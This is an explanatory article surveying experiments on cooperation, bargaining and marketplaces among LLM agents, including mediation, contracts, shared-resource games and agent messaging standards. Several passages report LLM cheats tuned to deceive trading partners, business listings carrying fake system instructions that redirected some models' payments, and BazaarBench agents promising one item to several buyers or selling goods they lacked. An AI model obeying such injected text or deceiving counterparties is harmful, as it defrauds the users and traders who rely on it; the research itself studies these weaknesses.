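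Mediation and contracts leave agents with less to work out because the group needs only one good proposal. In most games, at least one proposal won every agent's approval 70 to 90 per cent of the time. Contracts did better than mediation mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even to a good mediator. Once all the agents had signed a contract, choosing an action was simple.

Payments didn't benefit all models equally. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning earned 114 per cent on the same scale, more than it would have earned if everybody had cooperated. Claude earned 56 per cent, and the researchers describe it as sometimes "overly nice". A principal whose agent accepts bad terms can therefore lose out even when the group does well on average.

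### When users switch to better agents

Users may abandon an agent that earns too little, so Tewolde and colleagues also calculated how the population would change. They used replicator dynamics, a method from evolutionary game theory in which more successful types become more common. All six models started with equal shares. At each step, they multiplied each model's share by e^(0.1 × payoff), where the payoff is the model's average against the current population, and then rescaled the shares to add up to 1. For example, if two models have equal shares and earn 2 and 1, their shares become 52.5 and 47.5 per cent.

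| Device | Equal shares | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Selection removes the few agents that cooperate when there is no device. When any one of these three devices is in place, selection instead removes agents that defect or misunderstand the rules, and the remaining agents cooperate almost all the time. The researchers could not calculate this for reputation, because partners change every round and a match between two particular models has no separate payoff.

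Repetition benefits most, which is encouraging because it requires no trusted mediator and nobody to enforce payments. But the calculation only changes how common the six models are, so it cannot produce an agent built to exploit the others, which Tewolde and colleagues leave to future work. Models released since the experiment may also use the devices differently.

### A market with cheats

The agents in these games paid nothing to propose a contract or call on a mediator. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) notes that comparisons of such devices largely ignore their financial costs. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, tested such devices in a setting where using one at least takes time and attention.

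In their simulated market, 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3 traded three goods without money. Each agent could produce only one of the goods. Producing a unit lowered its payoff by 1, and consuming a unit of either other good raised it by 3. An agent that made two units, traded them for one unit of each other good and consumed those gained 6 − 2 = 4. An agent could also accept an offer, take the goods and deliver nothing. A fifth of all stocks spoiled every round, so hoarding was wasteful.

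The market ran for 200 rounds. After round 50, Ng and Shen added 4 programs that always cheated. They added another 4 after round 100 and 8 more after round 150, when cheats made up almost half of the population. The table shows the average utility of an honest agent over the whole run.

| Device | How it works | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | a neutral program carries out a trade if both sides delegate | 1,556 |
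| Network rewiring | agents drop bad partners and ask for new ones | 1,352 |
| Governance | a regulator warns, fines and suspends cheats | 1,288 |
| None | agents can only talk and remember | 1,209 |
| Contracts | an agent that breaks a signed contract pays 6 | 1,130 |
| Global reputation | everybody sees a trust score for each agent | 1,105 |
| Courts | victims pay 1 to file a complaint | 852 |
| Sanctions | agents pay 1 to make another agent lose 3 | 685 |

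Contracts came first in the CoopEval experiment, but here they did worse than having no device. The number of trades fell from 12,563 without a device to 2,717 with contracts. Utility fell by only 7 per cent, so agents must have gained about four times as much per trade, perhaps by exchanging more goods at once.

The amount of work each mechanism required explains part of the difference. In CoopEval, the agents agreed on and signed a single contract that covered every move in the game. In the market, every trade needed its own contract, which one agent had to propose and the other had to review and sign. The agents drew up 4,817 contracts, rejected 723 of them and let another 725 expire. The mediator required much less work. The agents voted on its rules at the start, and afterwards each side needed only one action to delegate a trade.

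The mediator and the contracts also enforced deals differently. When both sides delegated, the mediator exchanged the goods and neither could cheat. A contract only punished cheating afterwards, and agents broke 708 of the 3,330 contracts that came due. The penalty was fixed at 6, twice the value of one unit, which should deter an agent from cheating over one unit but possibly not over a larger delivery. In the database game, by contrast, any payment above 1 removes the entire gain from defecting. The experiment is therefore mainly evidence for guaranteed delivery over penalties. A contract that delivered the goods automatically would have had much the same effect as the mediator.

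Even in the row without a device, agents met the same 7 to 9 neighbours repeatedly, remembered how each had behaved and could warn others, so they already had repetition and an informal kind of reputation. This may be why they traded successfully without further help, and why an official trust score added nothing. Sanctions failed because of the second-order problem described above. Punishing a cheat helps everybody but makes the punisher worse off, so agents left it to others.

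### Smarter cheats

Ng and Shen then tried to break the mediated market with cheats that were themselves LLM agents, and rewrote the cheats' prompt six times to make them more harmful. In the most effective version, the cheats mentioned a real, checkable trade and then added a claim that no one could verify, such as that a partner was saving its best terms for somebody else. They also sent attractive offers that they never intended to honour.

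Honest agents' utility fell by 13.3 per cent, to 1,350. In the 50 rounds after the first cheats arrived, trades between honest agents dropped from 1,912 to 1,367. But honest agents that still trusted each other could trade safely through the mediator, and their average utility stayed positive in every round.

These results come from one model and a single run per condition. The first version of the hostile prompt raised honest agents' utility by 14 per cent. Ng and Shen suggest that the agents given this prompt cheated clumsily and provided extra trade, but chance alone might also produce differences of this size. They report no run of the unmediated market under the strongest attack, so it isn't clear how much of the market's resilience came from the mediator.

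### Contracts that agents write themselves

Contracts look more promising where agents can negotiate one agreement for a whole task. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents cross a board of red and blue squares. To enter a square, an agent must give up a chip of the same colour. One agent starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue ones. An agent earns 20 points for reaching the goal and 5 for each chip it has left.

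Suppose Red can reach the goal alone but Blue needs one red chip. Without help, Red gets 70 points and Blue gets nothing. If Red spends a chip on one of Blue's moves, Red drops to 65 and Blue gets 75. Blue can promise a favour in return, but Red has to help first and Blue may break its promise. Economists call this the hold-up problem. A contract can solve it by making Blue transfer 10 points to Red on reaching the goal, which leaves Red with 75 and Blue with 65.

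The agents negotiated such terms in conversation. In two versions, a language model turned the agreement into a structured record that the game enforced automatically. In a third, the agreement stayed in ordinary language, and the model reread the conversation before each move to decide whether the contract covered it. Wyse and colleagues found that contracts could produce better joint results than trading alone. Automatic enforcement prevents agents from breaking their promises, but they have to trust the model's interpretation of their words.

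### A lake with five fishermen

Many social dilemmas involve a shared resource that can run out. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, studied one in an experiment called GovSim. Five LLM agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches privately, learn what everybody took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. When the lake is full, the agents can take 50 tons a month, or 10 each, without reducing the next month's stock. If one takes 20 instead, the remaining 40 tons grow to only 80, which cuts the next month's safe catch to 40. The stock collapses if it falls below 5 tons.

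The researchers used the same mathematics for sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, and tested 15 models from that period. The best, GPT-4o, preserved the resource for a full year in 53.3 per cent of runs. Most of the others never did, and several exhausted it in the first month. Discussion reduced overuse by 21 per cent, and asking the agents what would happen if everybody acted as they did also helped. But when a greedy newcomer joined four GPT-4o agents that had had three months to settle into a pattern, the survival rate fell to 33.3 per cent.

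GovSim has repetition and communication but no enforcement. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) added elections. In each of six rounds, four candidates with personalities ranging from altruistic to competitive each proposed a policy for the resource, and the other agents elected one by plurality. The winner's policy guided the group, but each agent still chose its own catch. Across GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, groups with elected leaders had 55.4 per cent higher welfare than groups without leaders, and survived 128.6 per cent longer.

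These figures combine the effect of having a leader with the effect of electing one. The researchers also tested groups with a single permanent leader. The table shows some of the results, with welfare measured as the group's total catch.

| Leader | GPT-4o, 8 agents told to be honest | GPT-4o, 8 agents allowed to deceive | GPT-4.1, 20 agents told to be honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 118 | 100 |
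| Elected | 179 | 168 | 161 |
| Permanent, average of four types | 167 | 153 | 131 |
| Permanent, prosocial | 221 | 197 | 173 |
| Permanent, competitive | 101 | 100 | 105 |

A permanent leader who cared about the group did better than the average elected one in all three tests. Elections, however, protect a group from being stuck with a bad leader. Voters usually chose prosocial or altruistic candidates, and competitive ones often got no votes. The comparison with leaderless groups is not entirely fair, because those groups consisted only of neutral agents. The groups with elections included four candidates with personalities of their own, some of whom would have fished moderately even if they lost.

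### Laws that the agents vote down

An elected leader can only persuade, but the agents in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) can make binding laws for the lake. Each agent needs 7 units of fish per round to survive. Agents write laws as short programs that can cap catches, redistribute savings or expel a member. Software tests each proposal and shows the voters its immediate effects, and a majority can then enact it. Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini.

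When there was enough fish for everybody, the share of groups that lasted 12 rounds without anybody starving rose from 52.5 per cent without laws to 75 per cent with them, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In the harshest version, the lake's sustainable yield fell to 28 units, enough for only four of the five agents. Only 2.5 per cent of groups with laws then survived without starvation, and none without laws did.

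The agents often proposed laws that would have reduced demand by expelling an agent, but they rarely passed them. Across all versions of the game, 16.9 per cent of proposals had a preview that named the victim, and only 1.6 per cent of these passed. Rehm took one such law and varied only its timing. It won 8 per cent of votes when it would expel a named agent immediately, and 55 per cent when it would expel an agent only in a later round, so that the preview named nobody.

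Removing the vote helped less than giving the agents a common treasury. When one agent could enact laws alone, 15 per cent of groups survived the harshest version without starvation. The figure was 27.5 per cent when the agents kept the vote but started with 100 units in the treasury, and most of those surviving groups expelled nobody.

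## Bargaining and auctions over agent messaging standards

The agents in the lake and market experiments could make only the moves that one research team had programmed. Agents from different companies don't share a program, so they first need a common way to exchange messages. Two open standards now provide this, but they contain almost no rules for bargaining or auctions.

*Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) describes a restaurant manager's agent that urgently needs an ingredient. The agent reads the restaurant's stock records through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and asks suppliers' agents for prices and delivery times through Agent2Agent (A2A).

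### Tools and tasks

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an AI application to tools and data. A server describes its tools and their inputs, and the application calls the tools it needs. The MCP project released the current version on 28 July 2026. Every request now carries the protocol version and the client's identity and capabilities, so any copy of the server can answer it without a record of earlier requests. A client may ask what the server offers before calling a tool, but it doesn't have to. Support for long-running tasks has moved to an optional extension. The project plans to release the next version on 30 March 2027, according to *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026).

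A2A is a standard for connecting independent agents. Google launched it in April 2025, and the project froze version 1.0 on 12 March 2026 (Ghumare, *A2A v1.0*, 2026). A connector that the software company MuleSoft released in November 2026 still uses that version (MuleSoft, *A2A Connector Release Notes*, 2026). More than 150 organisations back the standard, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (*A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack*, 2026).

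The restaurant's order would run roughly as follows:

1. The supplier publishes an Agent Card, a file at a fixed web address that lists its agent's skills and explains how to reach it and log in.
2. The restaurant's agent sends a message containing text, a file or structured data. The supplier's agent answers directly or opens a task with its own number.
3. The task starts as "submitted" and then becomes "working". It can pause if the supplier's agent needs more input or authorisation. It ends as "completed", "failed", "canceled" or "rejected". (A ninth state covers tasks whose condition is unknown.)
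4. The supplier's agent returns the result, such as an order confirmation, as an artifact.

The restaurant's agent doesn't see the other agent's tools, memory or plans.

### What the standards leave open

The A2A specification uses the word "negotiate" mainly for technical choices, such as whether to exchange text or files. It doesn't specify whether a quoted price is binding, whose turn it is to make an offer or when an offer expires. A task can have the status "completed" even if it produced a bad deal. The status "rejected" means that the supplier's agent won't do the task, which is different from turning down an offer.

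The A2A specification warns developers not to rely on messages to deliver critical information, because a client that loses its connection may miss some of them. If the supplier's agent accepted an offer by message, it could treat the deal as closed while the restaurant's agent was still waiting for an answer. A bargaining protocol built on A2A should record the final terms in an artifact.

Developers can add such rules through extensions, which an agent lists on its card. They already add payment standards this way. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) defines the data that agents exchange at checkout, and the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) adds verifiable proof that the user authorised the payment. Two other standards from 2025 also deal with payments. OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol handles checkout between an agent and a shop, and Coinbase's x402 lets a website respond to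 a request with a price that an agent can pay immediately. These standards can help prove that the restaurant approved a payment of $90, but they can't show whether its agent could have bought the ingredient for $85.

### An older language for agents

An earlier generation of standards included rules for negotiation. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), founded in 1996, published a language in which every message named the act it performed, such as "propose", "accept-proposal" or "reject-proposal". A message could also name the protocol it belonged to and a deadline for the reply. FIPA published standard sequences of these messages, including a version of the Contract Net, and drafted rules for English and Dutch auctions. An A2A message identifies its sender only as "user" or "agent" and does not name the act it performs, so the receiver has to work out from the content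 whether the message is an offer or a question.

FIPA went further and defined the meaning of messages in terms of the sender's beliefs and intentions. An agent was supposed to inform another of a fact only if it believed it. The computer scientist Munindar Singh objected in 1998 that nobody outside a program can check what it believes. He proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. For example, if a supplier's agent agrees to deliver goods on Friday, anyone can check on Friday whether they have arrived.

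### Taking turns

Suppose the restaurant would pay up to $100 for the ingredient and the supplier would accept as little as $80, and both agents know this. A deal gives them $20 to divide. Under alternating offers, one agent proposes a division, and the other either accepts it or rejects it and makes the next proposal. Agent 1 values a dollar gained one round later at *d*₁ dollars, and agent 2 values it at *d*₂, where both numbers are between 0 and 1.

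The economist Ariel Rubinstein solved this game in 1982. Let *x* be the share that agent 1 keeps when it proposes, and *y* the share that agent 2 keeps when it proposes.

- If agent 2 rejects an offer, it can get *y* one round later, which is worth *d*₂*y* now. Agent 1 offers exactly that much, so 1 − *x* = *d*₂*y*.
- By the same reasoning, agent 2 offers agent 1 exactly what waiting is worth to it, so 1 − *y* = *d*₁*x*.

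Substituting the second equation into the first gives *x* = 1 − *d*₂(1 − *d*₁*x*), and therefore

*x* = (1 − *d*₂) / (1 − *d*₁*d*₂)

If both discount factors are 0.9, the first proposer gets 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53. A restaurant that proposes first would keep $10.53 of the $20 and pay $89.47. The supplier accepts immediately, so the agents lose nothing to delay. If the supplier were less patient, with a factor of 0.8, the restaurant's share would rise to 0.71. If the two factors are equal and close to 1, the split is almost equal, as under Nash's bargaining rule.

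Rubinstein also proved that this is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. Let *M* be the most that agent 1 could get as proposer in any such equilibrium. When agent 2 proposes, it never has to give agent 1 more than *d*₁*M*, so it can keep at least 1 − *d*₁*M*. It therefore won't accept less than *d*₂(1 − *d*₁*M*) one round earlier. So *M* ≤ 1 − *d*₂(1 − *d*₁*M*), which means *M* is no larger than the share in the formula. The same argument with the inequalities reversed shows that agent 1 can't get less than this share.

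The formula assumes that the agents can bargain forever, but software needs a deadline. Suppose both factors are 0.9 and neither agent gets anything if the deadline passes. The agent that makes the last offer can then demand everything. Working backwards from that offer gives these shares.

| Offers allowed | First proposer's share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 3 | 91% |
| 4 | 18% |
| 7 | 78% |
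| 8 | 30% |
| No limit | 53% |

Raising the limit from seven offers to eight cuts the first proposer's share by more than half. Rational agents would therefore bargain over the limit as hard as over the price, though a programmer might treat it as a technical setting.

In practice, neither agent knows the other's limit or patience. The supplier's agent can claim it can't go below $95, and the restaurant's agent may not be able to disprove it. Private values can prevent worthwhile deals, as Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem shows for the piano sale.

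### Turning rules into message checks

In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, published in August 2026, Albayaydh and Zhao write bargaining rules as constraints on A2A messages. Their protocol has three message types: offer, accept, and reject-and-exit. Every offer must contain a task number, a turn number, the proposed shares and the deadline. The turn number must rise by one with each offer, and nobody may change the deadline after the task begins.

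A program between the two agents checks each message before passing it on. If a message breaks a firm rule, the program returns it to the sender with an error and sets the task to "input required". If an offer is valid but looks like a mistake, the program forwards it with a warning. The program also records every message.

The same program can supervise a sealed-bid auction. Each bidder combines its bid with a random number and sends the auctioneer a digital fingerprint of the result. The bidder later reveals the random number, and the program checks that the bid still matches the fingerprint.

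| Statement | Can a program check it? |
|---|---|
| The offer came in turn and before the deadline | yes |
| The proposed shares add up correctly | yes |
| The bidder hasn't changed its bid | yes |
| The winner's price follows from the bids | yes, if it sees all the bids |
| The bid is what the item is worth to the bidder | no |
| Another customer has offered more, as the agent claims | no |

The last two statements depend on facts outside the protocol. A designer can address the first with a mechanism that makes honest bidding the best strategy, such as a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction, but the checker can't verify whether a bidder bid honestly.

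Some of the proposed rules also need revision. One requires that the shares the two agents claim in their latest offers total no more than 100 per cent of any item. Read literally, this forbids ordinary disagreement. If one agent asks for 60 per cent, the other can't also ask for 60 per cent, and even Rubinstein's agents, who each ask for 53 per cent when they propose, would break the rule. Another rule requires an agent to give a reason if it makes its own position worse two turns in a row. This might catch a confused agent, but it would also catch one making steady concessions, as the postmen's protocol allows. If several items are at stake, the checker may be unable to determine which offers are worse for the agent, because it doesn't have the agent's values.

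The auction rules stop bidders from changing their bids but offer little protection against the auctioneer. Each bid message contains both the bid and its fingerprint, so a dishonest auctioneer can read the bid and invent a rival one just below it. Sending only the fingerprint until bidding closes would be safer.

Someone also has to write new rules for each kind of deal. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, propose having language models draft rules for each new task, look for ways to exploit those rules, and then revise them. They describe how to evaluate this idea but have not yet tested it.

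### Free dialogue and formal offers

Albayaydh and Zhao tested their bargaining protocol with Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout, both weak models by the standards of late 2026. In each trial, two copies of the same model divided 100 units of A and 100 units of B. In the basic version, one agent valued A at 2 points a unit and B at 1, and the other had the opposite values. Giving each agent all of its preferred item yields the maximum of 400 points. Splitting both items equally sounds fair but yields only 300, 75 per cent of the maximum.

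The agents negotiated in free dialogue, with formal messages, or with formal messages and the checker. Each model completed 30 trials under each condition. Efficiency is the total value achieved as a percentage of the maximum. The table gives its average and standard deviation for trials that ended in agreement.

| Model | Condition | Agreements | Efficiency | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
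| Llama 3.1 8B | Free dialogue | 97% (corrected) | 75.3% | 10.2 points |
| | Formal messages | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 points |
| | With checker | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free dialogue | 93% | 76.1% | 9.3 points |
| | Formal messages | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 points |
| | With checker | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 points |

The agreement rates are weak evidence that structure helps. For Scout, the difference is two failed trials, both in the free-dialogue group. If structure had no effect, both failures would still occur in that group about a quarter of the time. Even with 30 successes in 30 trials, the true failure rate could be as high as about 10 per cent.

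Errors in measurement were larger than this difference. A program judged whether agents had agreed in free dialogue by searching their messages for the word "ACCEPT" and a split in a particular form. An early version reported agreement in 70 per cent of Llama 3.1's trials, and a corrected version reported 90 per cent in a new run. The researchers then read the three remaining failures and found that two were real agreements. One agent had stated the agreed split without writing "ACCEPT", and another had written the word on the wrong line. Counting these two raised the rate to 29 out of 30. In the third failure, an agent had "accepted" its own counteroffer. The researchers did not report a similar check of Scout's two failures, so its true rate may also be higher than 93 per cent.

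These errors still show a practical advantage of formal messages, because if software has to place the order, a deal it can't recognise is of little use.

The efficiency results are more informative. Formal messages raised Scout's efficiency by about 7 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance, but made almost no difference to Llama 3.1's. Adding the checker raised Llama 3.1's average by only 2.4 points and lowered Scout's by 0.7, but it made Llama 3.1's results much more consistent. The researchers also report more consistent results for Scout, but that change is small enough to be due to chance. They did not measure how much time the checker takes or how much money it costs.

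Under every condition, the agents left at least 16 per cent of the possible value unclaimed. The checker can't fix this because an equal split is a valid offer. The experiment didn't test Rubinstein's prediction, since delay didn't reduce the agents' scores.

### Exact bids and three-way deals

The researchers also ran a sealed-bid auction in which the winner paid the second-highest bid. The bidders valued the item at amounts such as 40, 65 and 90. The bidder with the highest value won in all 30 trials with each model. Scout's winning bid was 90 every time, whereas Llama 3.1's winning bids ranged from 75 to 100 and matched the bidder's value only once.

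With these values, the inaccurate bids did no harm, because any bid above 65 wins the item for 65. Against closer rivals, the same bids could have lost a worthwhile item or won one at a loss, as in the telephone auction. Checking only whether the right bidder won would miss this weakness. But Scout's perfect record is also limited evidence, because all 30 winning bids were for an item with the same value.

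A parsing error affected this experiment too. The program originally read the first number in a response as the bid, even when that number only labelled an item in a list of reasons. The researchers corrected the error and reran Scout's trials.

In their third experiment, three agents with private costs had to divide five tasks among themselves, and all three had to accept the same one of 243 possible assignments within six rounds. The researchers completed 24 trials before they reached their usage limit, and the agents agreed in only one. Because of a programming mistake, the dialogue that was meant to be free-form used the same strict message format as the structured version. Without transcripts, nobody can tell how much the format, the model or the demand for unanimity contributed to the failure.

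### Hand-written bargainers

Researchers have tested hand-written bargaining programs for much longer. In the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, which began in 2010, programs made alternating offers on several issues at once. They had three minutes to reach a deal and didn't have access to each other's preferences or strategies. Each program was tested against many opponents in several scenarios, and the one with the highest average score won.

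Eighteen teams entered the 2011 Automated Negotiating Agents Competition. The winning program, HardHeaded, conceded little until shortly before the deadline. Tim Baarslag and colleagues reported in 2013 that the programs that adapted most to their opponents coped well with many different rivals but did not necessarily win. The researchers also examined which programs the teams would switch to if they could copy each other, and concluded that a tournament score alone doesn't show how robust a strategy is.

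Albayaydh and Zhao's models bargained only with copies of themselves, so the results don't show how either would do against a different opponent, such as HardHeaded. The restaurant and its supplier could easily use different models, and the one with the tougher bargainer might take most of the $20 without breaking any rule the checker enforces.

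## Two marketplaces run by language-model agents

Personal agents that buy things and write to strangers are now consumer products. Forlini reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) that OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through accounts that the user connects. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Ortutay reports in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) that Meta launched a rival, Muse, in September and advertised that it can negotiate for its users.

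A shopper's agent usually deals with a website or a person. In two experiments, researchers also gave agents to the sellers and let both sides bargain in ordinary language without a structured protocol.

### A simulated restaurant market

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation by Microsoft Research. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or contractors, and an LLM agent acts for each. Every customer wants one to three specific items and one or two amenities, such as parking. A customer's agent can search for businesses, ask them questions and pay for an order. A business's agent answers and sends proposals that list items and prices. The customer's agent doesn't know at first which businesses meet the requirements, and the businesses don't know what the customer is willing to pay.

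A customer's utility from an order is

U = V × F − P

where P is the price and F is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. V is the customer's value for a complete match, which the researchers set at twice the average price of the items. For example, one customer wants a plate of crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. If the dish costs $11 on average, V is $22. She gains $12 by paying $10 at a restaurant that has both amenities. At a $9 restaurant without music, she loses the whole $9.

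Consumer welfare is the sum of these utilities over all customers. It leaves out the businesses' revenue, so a higher price counts as a loss even if it only moves money from customers to businesses.

### Longer lists, worse choices

The researchers first removed the need to search by giving each customer's agent the three best-matching businesses. GPT-4.1 and several other leading models then came close to the highest possible welfare. In a more realistic version, agents wrote their own queries and paged through lists of ten businesses selected by menu. The leading models did less well but still beat the simple rule of buying from the cheapest business with the right dishes.

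The number of search results made a large difference. *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft's web summary of the study, gives these approximate figures for the restaurant market, where the best possible welfare was about 2,200.

| Model | Welfare with 3 results | Welfare with 100 results | Messages per customer with 100 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,000 | 1,100 | 40 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 | 5–10 |
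| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 | 10–15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 | more than 110 |
| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 | 5–10 |

(The summary's text puts GPT-5's lower figure at 1,400, but its chart shows about 1,100, which fits the 44 per cent drop in the paper.)

A longer list would never hurt an ideal agent, because it could ignore the extra entries. The agents tested here fell short in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to few businesses, and often to ones that didn't sell what the customer wanted. Gemini wrote to far more but still made worse choices than it had with a shorter list. Bansal and colleagues suspect that irrelevant conversations add to the text a model has to keep track of and make it more likely that the first proposals to arrive are poor. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so its result may understate what the model can do.

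### The advantage of answering first

The agents tended to accept the first proposal they received. When they could choose among three, they chose the first 60 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the market, and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10- to 30-fold. In the contractor market, the advantage was only 4.5-fold for GPT-4.1, which chose the first proposal 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent.

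The exact ratios are unreliable because the published percentages are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each model made only about 15 purchases in each market. But every model that completed purchases favoured the first proposal.

It is less clear how much this haste harms customers. A companion test of list order used three identical businesses, so an agent lost nothing by taking the first offer. Bansal and colleagues conclude that businesses would gain more from faster replies than from better products, but this is true only if agents also pass up better offers that arrive later. Welfare fell as the lists grew longer, which suggests that agents sometimes do.

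Suppose three restaurants meet all the customer's requirements and offer her meal for $15, $10 and $9. The most expensive one replies first, and her agent accepts its offer, so she gains $7 instead of the $13 she would have gained from the cheapest. The other two restaurants then have little reason to keep their prices low, and would do better to spend the money on faster software.

The marketplace could easily remove the advantage of replying sooner by holding all proposals until a deadline and then delivering them together in random order. The Contract Net already had a deadline for bids in 1980.

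The agent would still have to compare the proposals, and *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gives some reason to expect that most models could. Kireyev had 28 models choose between New York hotels shown side by side. Five small models picked the first hotel at least 88 per cent of the time, but the other 23 did not simply follow the order.

### False claims and double sales

Bansal and colleagues also let businesses put dishonest text in their descriptions, including invented awards, fake reviews, scare stories about competitors and passages disguised as system instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune. GPT-4o and two small open models sent all their payments to the dishonest business when its description contained fake instructions. The invented awards and fake reviews also worked on the two small models.

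If businesses had to enter menus, prices and amenities in fixed fields, they would have less room to hide instructions. But a program that checks the fields can't tell whether a restaurant won an award it claims.

Nobody appears to have repeated these tests with the leading models of late 2026. The closest newer experiment is Wang, Shi and colleagues' *BazaarBench* (2026), a simulated second-hand market with 100 agents. After 30 simulated days, each of five models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, took over the same 20 agents for another week.

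Under ordinary instructions, all five models tried to promise the same item to several buyers. They did so more often when the researchers added sales targets and deadlines. When the researchers told the 20 agents to exploit other traders, the share of their agreed sales that went through despite a missing or overrated item rose from 15.4 to 33.4 per cent. Average weekly earnings per agent rose from $20 to $33, mostly from items the sellers never had.

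The double promises result partly from the market's rules. Wang and colleagues let a seller accept several offers for one item, as sellers on real sites can when they arrange deals by message. If the platform reserved an item as soon as the seller accepted an offer, a careless agent couldn't sell it twice. Missing and overrated goods are harder to prevent, because somebody has to check the goods. The platform could hold the buyer's money until the item arrives, much as the mediator in Ng and Shen's market carried out both sides of a trade.

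### Agents that sold real belongings

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office let agents trade their possessions. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. For a week, the agents advertised, haggled and closed deals on Slack without asking their users for approval.

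Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. One of the all-Opus runs was real, meaning that participants exchanged the goods its agents had traded. They learned which run it was only after completing a survey about all four. In the real run, agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

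The random assignment lets researchers estimate what the better model was worth. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if *p* is below 0.05.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Price as seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
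| Price as buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The median item cost $12, so these price differences are substantial. Each person took part in an average of 5.4 deals in the real run. At that rate, someone who bought and sold equally often would have lost about $14 over the week by having Haiku rather than Opus as an agent, and would also have missed some deals. Anthropic points out that the price estimates cover only completed sales and may be too high if Opus also found better opportunities.

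The price differences did not make the market less efficient. For example, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. The buyer got the bike in both cases, so using the weaker agent only shifted $27 from the seller to the buyer.

Missed deals may be more wasteful, because an item can stay with somebody who has no use for it. But if one agent fails to buy an item, another may buy it. The four runs produced 782 deals, an average of 195.5 per run, and the real run, in which everybody had Opus, produced slightly fewer than that average. So there is no sign in the published totals that weaker agents reduced the number of trades.

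Opus's advantage may come partly from more ambitious opening prices. It asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and competing buyers raised the price to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and got $35. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) reports that the final price in negotiations between frontier models still depends strongly on the first proposal.

### Did the losers notice?

Participants rated the fairness of each deal on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage, and warns that the same could happen in real markets.

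The survey is weak evidence for this. An average near 4 can also come from deals that were unfair in opposite directions. The participants ranked the four runs by what they had bought and sold, and 28 of them had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other. Of these, 17 ranked the Opus run higher and 11 ranked the Haiku run higher (*p* = 0.345). With so few people, the difference would have been significant only if at least 20 had favoured Opus, so many of them may still have noticed that one run had gone better for them.

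Telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect. Sellers who gave such instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, which explains almost all of the difference. Buyers who gave them didn't pay less. Participants chose their own instructions, whereas models were assigned at random, so this comparison is less convincing than the comparison of models. Anthropic mentions a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra in which users' prompts did affect how well their agents performed.

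### Stronger and weaker bargainers since then

Newer models still differ in bargaining skill. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), models ran a simulated online business for a year and bargained with suppliers that followed fixed rules. On a scale where accepting the supplier's first price scores 0.50, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.81 and Kimi K2.6 scored 0.60. The choice of model affected the score more than the type of supplier did.

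*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares how language models bargain when they have private information with the theoretical prediction that rational agents agree within two rounds whenever a deal can benefit both. More capable models achieved more of the possible gains and more reliably avoided contracts that left them worse off than no deal.

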